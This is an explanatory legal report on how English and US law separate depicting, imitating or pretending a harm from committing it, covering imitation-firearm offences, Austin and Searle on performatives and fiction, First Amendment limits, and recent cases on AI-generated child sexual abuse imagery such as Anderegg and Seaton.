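# How law separates depicting a harm from doing it, and what that means for AI-generated media and AI agents

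## What law means by an act, a depiction and a pretence

Criminal law forbids acts that people often depict, copy or act out without committing them. A film shows a murder, a child aims a plastic pistol, and a novelist writes a blackmail letter for a character to send. Legislatures and courts have to decide when an imitation counts as the real act, and when it is wrong for a separate reason. The problem is much older than computers, but synthetic media (images, audio, video or documents that AI has made or altered) have made it common, because someone with no skill can now produce a convincing photograph of an event that never happened. English and United States law treat the problem differently, partly because an American court can strike down a statute that punishes speech and an English court cannot.

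### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide most offences into a conduct element, which is what a person must do or bring about, and a mental element, which is what the person must intend, know or consciously risk in doing so. Someone who walks off with a stranger's umbrella has met the conduct element of theft, but if they honestly believed it was theirs, they lack the dishonesty that theft requires.

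The conduct element differs greatly between offences. Murder requires a death. A threat to kill requires only words, and in English law the speaker must intend the hearer to fear that the killing will happen but need not plan to kill anyone. Common assault consists in making a person expect immediate unlawful force, so a fist that stops an inch short is enough. A fake gun cannot cause a bullet wound where an offence requires one, but it can frighten a cashier as well as a real gun can where the offence requires fear.

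Possession offences require the least proof of the defendant's state of mind. In England, having a firearm without a certificate is an offence whatever the owner intends to do with it. According to *Firearms*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew they had something, but what they thought it was does not matter. A person who sincerely believes a real pistol is a toy can therefore be guilty of possessing it, though the same kind of belief would defeat some other charges.

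### One gun in four settings

English law defines a firearm mainly by what it can do and an imitation firearm by how it looks. Under section 57 of the Firearms Act 1968, the main kind of firearm is a barrelled weapon that can discharge a missile with more than one joule of energy at the muzzle. An imitation firearm is "any thing which has the appearance of being a firearm", whether or not it can shoot.

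A framed photograph of a revolver fits neither. Owning the photograph is not a firearms offence, but the photograph may help to prove one. If the man in the picture has no certificate, it is evidence that he held the gun, and his possession of the gun is the crime. If he then posts the print to a former partner with a date written underneath, the picture becomes part of a message. A prosecutor would then look to the law of threats, where the conduct element is communication and the mental element is the intent to cause fear.

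A realistic toy gun is an imitation firearm, but an adult who merely keeps one at home commits no offence, provided that it can't readily be converted into a working gun. Most of the offences that the CPS lists for imitations require something besides the object, such as a public place, a trespass or a criminal intention. However, it is an offence to sell any imitation firearm to a person under 18. With some exceptions, it is also an offence to make, import or sell one that is indistinguishable from a real gun for all practical purposes, even if the seller has no criminal intention.

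If someone walks into a shop and points the toy gun at the cashier, it still cannot fire, but the conduct and intention have changed. Robbery in English law is stealing with force, or stealing while putting or seeking to put someone in fear of immediate force, and a thief can do the latter with a toy gun. Section 16A of the 1968 Act adds a separate offence of possessing a firearm or imitation firearm with intent to make a person believe that they or someone else will suffer unlawful violence. The offence is complete even if the cashier is not frightened. Section 16, on possession with intent to endanger life, covers only real firearms and ammunition.

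An actor who makes the robber's movement on stage does not commit assault. The other actor expects no attack, so the conduct element is missing, and the first actor does not intend the other to expect one, so the mental element is missing too. Section 19 also forbids having an imitation firearm in a public place, and the Act's definition of a public place includes premises that the public may enter on payment, which covers many theatres. The actor relies on an exception in the offence itself, for anyone with "lawful authority or reasonable excuse". The company that supplied a realistic prop relies on a separate statutory defence for theatrical performances and rehearsals. If someone has put a live round in the prop and the shot kills a person, the actor's innocent intention rules out murder, but a court may have to decide whether somebody's carelessness amounts to manslaughter.

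### Depiction, record, imitation and pretence

The photograph, the toy and the performance each relate differently to a real shooting, though people ordinarily call all of them "fake" or "not real". This report uses four terms to distinguish them.

A depiction is an image, sound or text that shows a real or imaginary event or thing. A record is a photograph or recording made by capturing light or sound from the event itself, so it is evidence that the event happened. Security footage of a robbery is both a depiction and a record, while a drawing or AI-generated video of the robbery is only a depiction, however realistic it is.

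The distinction between recording an event and depicting it matters in law because many laws about photographs rest on what a photograph proves or on what happened in front of the lens. Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, applies it to deepfakes, synthetic media that show an identifiable real person doing or saying something they did not. Sobel argues that photographs and video record events while deepfakes only depict them, and that a good reason for regulating records is not necessarily a good reason for regulating depictions. Noti-Victor (2025), in *Deepfakes Deconstructed*, a review of an earlier draft, traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who separated signs that point to a real phenomenon, such as photographs, from signs that only resemble one, such as drawings.

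Real files don't always fit just one of the two classes, so it is useful to ask exactly what an image records. A photograph of a robbery in a play records two actors and depicts a crime. A deepfake made from holiday photos contains real traces of a face but none of the event it shows.

An imitation is an object or file made to resemble another kind of thing. The toy gun and a forged passport are both imitations. A picture of a banknote in a history book depicts money, but the same design printed at full size on both sides of the right paper imitates it. One file can do both. For example, an audio file of a child's cloned voice begging a parent for ransom depicts the child speaking and imitates a live telephone call.

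Pretence is copying an act without meaning it as that act, as people do on a stage or in a game. It is the hardest of the four to define, because the outward movements may be identical to those of the real act. The philosophers of language J. L. Austin, in Britain, and John Searle, in the United States, tried to explain what distinguishes the two.

### Austin on the stage and Searle on fiction

Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, studied utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as those used to bet, name a ship, marry or promise. He called them performatives and listed six conditions for their success. If the procedure goes wrong, for example because the ship's purser conducts the wedding instead of the captain, the act misfires and nobody is married. If the procedure goes right but the speaker is insincere, the act still takes effect, so a person who says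 "I promise" without meaning to keep it has still promised.

Austin says that a performative is "in a peculiar way hollow or void" if an actor says it on the stage, or if it appears in a poem or a soliloquy. He names no particular performative there, but promises and orders are among the book's examples, so an actor who vows on stage to pay a debt owes nothing, and a stage king's order binds no one in the audience. An insincere promise does bind, so a private lack of seriousness cannot be what makes the actor's words void. Something about the setting must do it. A defendant who says afterwards "I was only joking" is asking to be treated like the actor, but may deserve to be treated like someone who made an insincere promise.

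Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* calls language spoken on a stage "parasitic" on normal use and sets it aside. The book leaves open three questions that courts face: what makes a place a stage, who has to know that it is one, and what follows when a listener arrives late and doesn't know.

The remark also covers less than it seems to. Promising and marrying exist by convention, so a change of convention can cancel them, but it can't cancel a bite. In a separate essay, *Pretending* (1957–8), Austin imagines a party guest who is told to pretend to be a hyena and bites a piece out of another guest's calf. The guest has not become a hyena, but the bite is real. Austin also describes a man who pretends to be cleaning windows while he notes the valuables inside. The man really does clean the windows. A person can therefore pretend to do something while actually doing it, and "he was only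 pretending" does not settle whether the act took place.

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, takes up the case that Austin put aside. He begins with the obligations that come with asserting something. A newspaper reporter who writes that officials rejected a plan is committed to the statement being true and to believing it, must be able to give evidence for it, and must not be saying what everyone present already knows. A novelist who writes that a lieutenant pottered in a Dublin garden in 1916 has none of these obligations, because she is pretending to assert it.

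To pretend can mean to deceive, as when someone pretends to be President Nixon to get past the White House guards, or to act something out without deceiving anyone, as when someone plays him in a game of charades. Fiction is pretence of the second kind, and it works because writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments. Pretending still involves a real act. A person who pretends to hit somebody really moves an arm and a fist, and a novelist really writes the sentence.

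Searle concludes that the author's intention, not any feature of the text, makes a text fiction. This is awkward for a court, because it means a threatening letter and a page of a thriller may match word for word. Not everything in a novel is fiction, either. The Dublin in the story is the real Dublin, and Searle reads the first line of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, as a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. By the same reasoning, a story could contain a genuine threat.

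Searle admits that he does not explain how a pretended statement can carry a serious message, and there was no general theory of this at the time. Looking to the author's intention also doesn't help with a hearer who mistakes the pretence for reality and is harmed. It assumes an author who has intentions, which is a difficulty when the words or actions come from an AI agent, a system that can send messages or spend money through software tools. Philosophers still dispute Searle's central claim. *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends a view that Searle rejected, that making fiction is its own kind of speech act rather than a pretended version of another. This dispute matters little in law, because on either account the novelist is not telling the reader that the events happened.

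### How far the state may punish speech

Even a depiction that does harm may have constitutional protection. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and "speech" includes pictures, films and much symbolic behaviour. When a law singles out speech for its content, a court asks whether the speech falls into one of a few unprotected categories, such as defamation, fraud, true threats (serious expressions of intent to commit unlawful violence) and obscenity (sexual material that fails a three-part test). Outside those categories, the court normally applies strict scrutiny, which few laws pass. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

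*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* recounts that the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal district judge found that a California law against political deepfakes discriminated by content and did not fit the unprotected categories of defamation or fraud. The judge accepted that protecting free and fair elections was a compelling interest, but the law failed because California had less restrictive ways to pursue it.

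English law has no equivalent bar. Parliament may forbid any depiction, and no court can strike the Act down. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must read statutes compatibly with the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights where they can, and may declare a statute incompatible where they cannot. The statute stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. English disputes about imitations therefore tend to be about what an Act covers, while American ones are often about whether the legislature had the power to pass the law.

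### Four views on when punishment may begin

There are four competing views on what justifies punishing a depiction, an imitation or a pretence. They can overlap, and a legislature may follow one for guns and another for pictures.

- The state may punish only harm that someone does in making or using the image. A photograph of real child abuse qualifies because a child suffered in front of the camera, and an invented picture does not unless somebody uses it to hurt a person.
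- The state may punish an imitation that works like the original. A toy gun can empty a till and a forged passport can get its holder across a border, so the law may treat them much as it treats the real thing.
- The speaker's meaning and the audience's understanding decide. The same sentence can be a crime in a letter and a line in a play, and a court has to find out what the speaker meant by it and what the people who heard it took it to be.
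- Some images deserve punishment for the wrong they do to the person shown, even if they deceive nobody. A sexual deepfake is the usual example, because a caption that admits the fake leaves the person's face and body on display as before.

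## The view that only harm done in making or using an image may be punished

The harm view is the narrowest of the four views, and its best support comes from United States law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images of children. The Supreme Court lets legislatures ban photographs of real abuse, but in 2002 it refused to let Congress ban invented pictures just because they look like such photographs. Lawyers call these invented pictures virtual CSAM. They are made without using a real child and show no identifiable child. Some countries, including England, ban much of this material outright.

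Few people would defend these images for their own sake, so they are a hard test of the view, and AI has made it harder. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in Chicago that the judges had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw", but that only the Supreme Court could redraw them.

### Obscene films and photographs of real children

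In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film, and a Georgia court convicted the owner of possessing obscene matter. Obscenity is an unprotected category of speech, and the Supreme Court later settled the test for it in *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient (roughly, shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

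The Court reversed Stanley's conviction all the same. Georgia had argued that it could protect his mind from the effects of obscenity, and the Court replied that a state has no business telling a man alone in his house what he may read or watch. The ruling did not protect the films, so Georgia could still prosecute whoever sold them to him. In later cases the Court held that nobody has a right to import obscene films or carry them across state lines, even for private use. A footnote in *Stanley* recognized that a state might have compelling reasons to ban possession of some other kinds of material.

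*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a seller. Paul Ferber, who ran a bookshop in Manhattan, sold an undercover officer two sexual films of young boys. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscenity but convicted him under a New York law against distributing sexual performances by children under 16, for which prosecutors did not have to prove obscenity. The Supreme Court upheld that law. Lee's opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints in full, sets out the Court's five reasons:

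1. Protecting children from sexual exploitation is a government objective "of surpassing importance".
2. Distribution is bound up with the abuse, because the film is a permanent record of what happened to the child, and its circulation adds to the injury.
3. Advertising and selling the films gives people a financial motive to make them.
4. The value of such performances and photographs is at best very modest.
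5. Placing this material outside the First Amendment is consistent with the Court's earlier decisions on other kinds of speech.

The second and third reasons depend on a real child. A drawing is not a record of anyone's abuse, and an artist can make and sell one without hurting a child. The fourth reason would apply to a drawing as easily as to a photograph, but the Court confined the new category to live performances and visual reproductions of them. It suggested that a film-maker who needed such a scene could simulate it or use an adult who looked younger, and so treated pretence as a lawful alternative to the real act.

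*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) brought the two lines of cases together. Police found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Clyde Osborne's home, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court held by six votes to three that Ohio could punish possession, though it ordered a new trial because the jury instructions were faulty. Ohio wanted to destroy a market that exploited children, not to control Osborne's thoughts, and a ban on possession might reduce demand. The Court added that the pictures permanently recorded the victims' abuse, and that some evidence suggested offenders used such pictures to seduce other children.

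### The government's four arguments in Ashcroft

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor, even if it was made without a real child. The law expressly covered computer-generated pictures. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged it, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" wording. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five of the nine justices, and Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result for different reasons.

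Congress had not limited the ban to obscene pictures, so it also covered works of serious value, and Kennedy gave the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, in which Juliet is only 13. The government therefore had to rely on *Ferber*, but Kennedy replied that *Ferber* rested on how the material was made, not on what it showed. The Court left aside morphed images, which are innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, because they affect those children's interests.

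The government then offered four reasons for banning virtual images even though no child had posed for them. The first was grooming, since an adult might show a child such pictures to persuade the child to take part in similar acts. The Court answered that the state may punish an adult who gives a child unsuitable material or solicits a child for sex, but may not keep material from all adults because a child might see it. It added that offenders also misuse cartoons, video games and sweets, which are not banned for that reason.

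This answer is in tension with *Osborne*, where the Court gave grooming as one reason for a ban. Kennedy read *Osborne* as a decision about the children in the photographs. On that reading, grooming can strengthen the case for banning images that have a real victim, but it can't justify a ban alone. A convincing fake may work as well for grooming as a photograph does, as Congress found in 1996, so if usefulness to an offender were enough, the law could ban virtual images on the same ground as real ones.

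The government also argued that virtual images whet the appetites of people attracted to children and so encourage them to commit abuse. Kennedy replied that the mere tendency of speech to encourage crime does not justify a ban, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the pictures and any abuse. He left open whether the government could ban the pictures if it proved a "significantly stronger, more direct connection".

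The government next argued that it could not eliminate the trade in real images while virtual ones circulated. The Court found this implausible. If buyers treated the two as interchangeable, virtual images would drive real ones out of the market, since few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if they could make the same product with a computer.

That reply assumes that people abuse children to sell pictures. But Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, quote a 2003 Senate committee finding that the pictures were a byproduct of the abuse and not the main reason for it. If the committee was right, cheap fakes may not displace much real abuse. But the same finding weakens the government's argument, because someone who abuses a child for reasons other than money won't stop when a market closes.

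The government's last argument was that if experts could no longer tell a photograph from a computer image, defendants would claim that their real pictures were virtual, and prosecutors would struggle to convict them. Its solution was to ban both. Kennedy rejected this on a principle that applies well beyond this subject, that protected speech "does not become unprotected merely because it resembles" unlawful speech.

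### Two warnings about technology

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban on virtual images but struck it down for films with young-looking adults. She thought improving technology would soon make the law against real images all but impossible to enforce. She also proposed narrowing the statute by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which would have excluded cartoons and most drawings from the ban.

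Thomas voted against the ban because the government's fear that defendants would escape conviction by claiming their pictures were computer-generated had not yet come true. Defendants had begun to make that claim, but the government could not name one whom a court had acquitted because of it. If technology later defeated such prosecutions, he wrote, the government might well have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful speech to enforce the law against real abuse.

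His reasoning would justify banning a harmless picture because it makes other people harder to prosecute. Someone who holds the harm view could accept this only by counting an obstacle to law enforcement as a harm, and then the size of the obstacle would matter a great deal. A person who keeps an invented image on a private laptop adds almost nothing to the obstacle, while a site that publishes thousands of them may waste many hours of police time.

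### What Congress did in 2003

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which took three routes around the decision. The first relied on obscenity law. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code forbids producing, distributing, receiving or possessing an obscene visual depiction "of any kind", including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting, that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors do not have to show that the minor exists. A first offender faces five to twenty years in prison for producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, the same range as for distributing photographs of real abuse.

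A second branch of the section covers images of certain graphic acts and requires only one of the three parts of the *Miller* test, that the image lack serious value. A federal judge in Iowa held that branch invalid in *United States v. Handley* (2008), but the Eleventh Circuit appeals court declined to strike it down in *United States v. Dean* (2011).

Section 1466A does not fit the harm view well, because a jury applying *Miller* decides whether an image offends the community and whether it has serious value, without having to decide whether making or using it hurt anyone. Hall and Carpenter argue that the obscenity requirement protects very little, since most jurors will find any sexual picture of a child offensive. The serious-value test still protects the plays and films that worried Kennedy, but not someone with a crude drawing that nobody would call art.

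The second route was a new definition, close to the one O'Connor had suggested. Federal law now treats a computer-generated image as child pornography, obscene or not, if it is "indistinguishable" from an image of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary person would think it showed one. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. The Senate committee called this an absolute defence and said it had written the bill to work within the limits of *Ashcroft*.

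The defence requires the defendant to prove that the speech was lawful. Kennedy had objected to a narrower version in the 1996 law because someone who did not make a picture may be unable to prove who was in it, or whether anyone was. The objection is stronger for AI images. A person who generated a picture may still have the prompt and the software, but a person who downloaded it usually has only the file. The committee thought that wholly virtual pictures would stay "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future, so nearly all realistic images would show real children and the burden would rarely fall on anyone innocent. Image generators have made that assumption false. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the new definition is constitutional.

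The third route concerned offers. In 2002 the Court had also struck down a ban on material that someone had advertised as showing minors, partly because a later owner could be guilty of possessing it regardless of what it showed. Congress replaced that ban with an offence aimed at the person who makes the offer or request. It covers anyone who advertises, distributes or solicits material in a way that reflects a belief, or is meant to make others believe, that it is obscene CSAM or CSAM showing a real child.

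The Court upheld that offence by seven votes to two in *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which a man had offered in an internet chat room to trade sexual pictures of a small child. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment does not protect an offer to enter an illegal transaction, even when the speaker is mistaken about the facts and could never complete it. A person is therefore guilty if they sell a generated picture as a photograph of a real child or offer a photograph that does not exist. They are not guilty if they offer a generated picture that is not obscene and openly describe it as generated.

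Justice David Souter objected in dissent that prosecutors could now punish people for trading pictures that *Ashcroft* protects, simply because they were mistaken about the facts. His objection has some force when the mistake is honest, but much less when a seller lies, because the lie adds to demand for pictures of real abuse.

### The prosecution of Steven Anderegg

The first major appeal on AI-generated images under these rules began in October 2023, when Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported a user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. According to the government, the user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated CSAM and had said in messages that he made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background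 in AI, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he had generated hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children on his laptop. It concedes that the images in the charges do not show a real child and cannot be linked to one.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing at least one. Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the indictment, but Chief Judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed before trial, so the appeals court assumed the allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

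The Seventh Circuit agreed with Peterson on 25 August 2026. The government had tried to distinguish *Stanley* by pointing out that prosecutors must prove a link with interstate commerce. It said it would prove the link by showing that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the model from the internet. According to LAW.co's text of the opinion, the judges answered that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the requirement exists mainly to give Congress power to legislate. At the hearing, the government had conceded that the possession charge rested solely on what Anderegg kept at home.

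The government also suggested that *Stanley* protects only obscene pictures of adults, relying on a sentence in *Williams* that mentions adults. The judges replied that the decision in *Stanley* had depended on where the films were kept, not on what they showed.

The remaining precedent was *Osborne*, which allows a state to punish possession at home when the pictures show real children. The government argued that it should also cover virtual images because they help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make it harder to prove that real images are real. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in *Ashcroft* in 2002. It had left room for stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse, but the appeals judges compared the government's new brief with its *Ashcroft* brief and found the same claims.

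The government's one new point was that Section 1466A covers only obscene images, while the 1996 law was not limited to them. Obscenity lacks First Amendment protection, but *Stanley* protects a person at home even when the material itself is unprotected. The government therefore still needed a reason like Ohio's, and its only candidates were the four that the Supreme Court had rejected.

The other three charges remain. Distribution and transfer fit the harm view reasonably well, especially transfer, because the government says that a real child received the pictures. The production charge fits poorly, because if Anderegg made the images at home, and made some of them only for himself, it is hard to see what harm he did by generating those files that he didn't do by keeping them. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* protects private production, because the appeal concerned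 only possession.

The decision may protect few people in practice, because anyone who has a generated picture either made it or got it from someone else, and section 1466A punishes both production and receipt. The ruling helps defendants most when prosecutors can prove that a file is on a laptop but not how it got there.

Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He recalled the warnings by Thomas and O'Connor and said that, according to some experts, they may have come true. He cited NCMEC's evidence that generated images strain investigators' resources and make real victims harder to identify. He noted that offenders may disguise real photographs as generated ones, and that some image generators may have been trained on real abuse images, which might connect them to demand for such material.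 But he considered the record in Anderegg's case too limited to settle these questions. His sources describe a growing burden on police, but he names no defendant who escaped conviction because prosecutors could not prove that a child was real, the evidence Thomas had looked for in 2002.

Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also want the Supreme Court to revisit the subject. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at scale, and that the reasons for their decision deserve another look. But Thomas and O'Connor did imagine much of the problem, and the majority knew of their warnings when it ruled. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography.

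News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions neither a rehearing in *Anderegg* nor a petition to the Supreme Court. The government's ordinary 90-day period to file a petition ended on 23 November, but a request for rehearing would have restarted it, and a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

### Whether other appeals courts disagree

The nearest thing to a conflicting decision is *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), from the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota. Three judges upheld Seaton's conviction for receiving three obscene anime pictures of boys with an adult woman. Seaton argued that no real child appeared in them. The judges held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional, and that *Ashcroft* did not help him because the law in that case also covered images that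 were not obscene. They also upheld his conviction for possessing images of real children, which investigators had recovered from deleted files.

Prosecutors had charged Seaton with receiving the cartoons, not with keeping them at home, and the judges did not discuss *Stanley*. They did rely on *United States v. Buie* (2019), in which the same court upheld the possession offence that Anderegg later challenged. But Buie had challenged the offence as a whole. Anderegg argued only that it could not apply to his own conduct, and that argument can succeed even when a challenge to the whole law fails.

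The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Whorley* (2008) is also compatible with *Anderegg*. Whorley had received obscene cartoons on a public computer in a Virginia state office, and the judges distinguished *Stanley* because the charge concerned moving the material, not merely possessing it. So the circuits do not yet conflict directly, but they could if the Eighth Circuit applied its broad wording to someone who had only kept a generated image at home.

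Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, asking what interest the government can have in a picture that nobody could mistake for a real child. They apply the harm view strictly, so they concede that AI images may be different, because the government may be unable to tell whether a child was involved. Section 1466A does not distinguish cartoons from realistic images. In the Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026), the government gave up its right to respond unless the justices asked it to. The Court does not normally take a case without asking for a response. Five months later, the Seventh Circuit still treated *Ashcroft* as binding.

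### How the rules apply to a generated image

The table assumes a wholly generated image with no identifiable child in it, and a prosecution under federal law.

| The image | Main charge | Position under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene and kept at home | Possession under section 1466A | *Anderegg* bars the charge in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Courts elsewhere must follow *Stanley* but need not read it the same way. Prosecutors may still charge production or receipt. |
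| Obscene and sent to an adult | Distribution under section 1466A | The charge can proceed even if the adult asked for the image. The adult may be guilty of receiving it. |
| Obscene and sent to a child | Distribution, and a separate transfer charge if the child is under 16 | Both charges can proceed. *Stanley* gives no right to send obscene material to anyone. |
| Not obscene | None under the obscenity branch of section 1466A; a realistic image may meet the "indistinguishable" definition | *Ashcroft* protects the image, but the defendant may have to prove that nobody used a real child to make it. Offering it as a picture of a real child is a crime under *Williams*, and a state may punish an adult who shows a child unsuitable material. |

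## The view that an imitation may be punished if it works like the original: guns

The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft* that a lawful picture does not become unlawful merely because it looks like an unlawful one. With guns, the law often treats a realistic imitation like the real thing. A person who robs an American bank with a plastic revolver can face the same maximum sentence for armed bank robbery as someone with a loaded pistol. People who support this treatment think the imitation's effects on the cashier and the police justify the punishment, even though it cannot fire.

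### An unloaded gun and a toy

In July 1984 two men robbed a bank in Baltimore. One displayed a handgun and told everyone to put their hands up while the other took about $3,400. A police officer caught them as they left, and the gun turned out to be unloaded. Federal law at the time set a maximum of 20 years in prison for bank robbery, but 25 if the robber assaulted someone or endangered a life with a "dangerous weapon or device".

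In *McLaughlin v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an unloaded handgun is a dangerous weapon. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, gave three reasons. Guns are made and sold for a dangerous use, so the law may presume that a gun is always dangerous. Displaying a gun frightens ordinary people, which creates an immediate danger that somebody will respond with violence. A robber can also hit someone with the gun.

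Stevens wrote that each reason was sufficient alone. This mattered for later cases because only the argument about fear and violent responses applies to a toy gun. Nobody makes toy guns for a dangerous use, and a light plastic one is a poor club. A footnote in the opinion also supports applying that argument to imitations. When Congress debated the provision in 1934, members treated the fear that a wooden gun causes as enough to make it "dangerous".

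The Ninth Circuit took this view in *United States v. Martinez-Jimenez* (1989). Gilbert Martinez-Jimenez and an accomplice bought a toy gun at a department store a few hours before they robbed a bank in Bellflower, California. Martinez-Jimenez ordered people to lie on the floor while his accomplice took the cash. Three witnesses, including a customer who owned several handguns, thought he was holding a real revolver. He testified that he had held the toy against his leg to hide it, and the trial judge accepted that he had kept it pointed down at his side.

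The judge acquitted him of carrying a firearm, because a toy does not meet the federal definition of one, but convicted him of armed bank robbery. On appeal he argued that a toy held in this way would not frighten an average person or provoke a violent response. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and described three ways in which a toy does some of the same harm as a real gun:

- It makes the victims more afraid.
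- The police have to plan a slower and more careful response, because they must assume that lives are in danger.
- Officers and guards become more likely to use deadly force, and their bullets may hit victims, bystanders or the robbers.

The appeal judges also rejected the argument that the witnesses had simply made a mistake. People who think they are facing a deadly weapon cannot be expected to examine it critically, and the police have to act before they know whether it is real. It is fair to hold the person who causes such a mistake responsible for its consequences.

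### How this differs from punishing harm

Someone who holds the harm view could accept much of this reasoning, since the toy frightens real people and may get them shot. But the armed robbery rule punishes a risk that usually comes with this kind of object, and it does not require proof that the toy made things worse in the particular case. As far as the two opinions show, nobody fired a shot in either robbery, and the Ninth Circuit cited two newspaper reports to support its claim that such confrontations often end in gunfire.

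A robber who expects the same sentence for a toy gun as for a real one has less reason to leave the real one at home, which is an argument for treating the toy more leniently. Federal law partly addresses this with a separate, heavier charge for firearms, which Martinez-Jimenez avoided by proving that his gun was a toy. The firearm charge therefore depends on what the object can do, while the armed robbery charge depends on what it leads people to expect.

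An imitation that nobody sees does not have these effects. *Assault/Use Of Dangerous Weapon During Bank Robbery*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, applies *McLaughlin* to realistic toys and hoax bombs, but only if the robber displays them. It cites *United States v. Perry* (1993), in which the Sixth Circuit held that a robber does not "use" a toy gun that stays hidden throughout the robbery.

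### Fingers, pipes and a bottle in England

Under the Firearms Act 1968, English judges have had to decide what counts as a "thing" that looks like a firearm, and who judges its appearance. In *Morris and King* (1984), the defendants bound two metal pipes together to look like a double-barrelled shotgun. The case note *Regina v Morris* records that the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The jury had to ask whether the pipes looked like a firearm when the defendants had them, and could consider the witnesses' evidence and its own view of the pipes.

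According to the Law Gazette's *R v Bentham*, Bentham went to the house of a man who he believed owed him money. He was holding no object, but he pointed his fingers at the man from inside his own jacket and demanded all the money in the house. He admitted robbery but disputed the charge of possessing an imitation firearm. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction on that charge in 2003, reasoning that Parliament had meant the offence to reflect what the victim perceived.

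The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reversed the decision in 2005. The case note *Bentham, Regina v* quotes the central reason: "One cannot possess something which is not separate and distinct from oneself." A hand is part of a person, so the person does not possess it. The Lords also refused to use the purpose of the Act to create an offence that Parliament had not written. Bentham was still guilty of robbery, which does not require an imitation gun.

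A year later, in *R v Williams* (2006), the Court of Appeal rejected the same argument from a man who had used a bottle. During a supermarket robbery, John Williams told an assistant he had a gun and tapped a carrier bag on a hatch, making a metallic sound. The assistant thought he was holding something long and straight inside the bag. Williams later told the police that he had only pretended to have a gun, and handed over the bottle.

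Williams had pleaded guilty to having an imitation firearm with intent to commit an offence. Under a sentencing law that Parliament has since replaced, that conviction required the judge to give him a life sentence for the robbery, with a minimum term of two years. After *Bentham*, an official commission that investigates possible miscarriages of justice sent his case back to the Court of Appeal. The judges dismissed the appeal because a bottle, unlike a hand, is a thing. They said an unaltered stick or table leg in a bag might also look like a firearm.

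They also said that a jury must judge how the object looked, not what the defendant said it was. A claim to have a gun may help show how a bag looked to the person facing it, but it cannot make a bag that looks like shopping an imitation firearm. Williams had admitted the offence, so no jury decided how convincing his bag was.

Bentham won and Williams lost because of the wording of the Act, not the effect on the victim, who may find fingers in a jacket as frightening as a bottle in a bag. Parliament could have a good reason for requiring an object. Without that requirement, the offence might cover anyone who merely says they have a gun, and English law already has separate offences for threats made in words.

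### A victim who knew the gun was not real

In *K v DPP* (2006), the High Court considered the opposite situation, in which the imitation fooled nobody. Two boys at a care home had bought BB guns, which fire plastic pellets. When a care worker told one of them, K, to take his gun off the premises, the other boy pointed a gun at the worker's head and threatened to shoot him in the face. K then pointed his own gun and said "Pow". The worker knew they were BB guns, but the threats intimidated him and he did not return to work at the home.

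The magistrates convicted K under section 16A, which bans possessing a firearm or imitation firearm with intent to make someone believe that violence will be used. The defendant must intend to cause that belief "by means" of the firearm or imitation, so K's lawyer argued that the victim had to think the gun was real. The High Court rejected this argument because the BB gun looked like a firearm and K had meant the worker to fear violence. What the worker knew about the gun could affect only the sentence.

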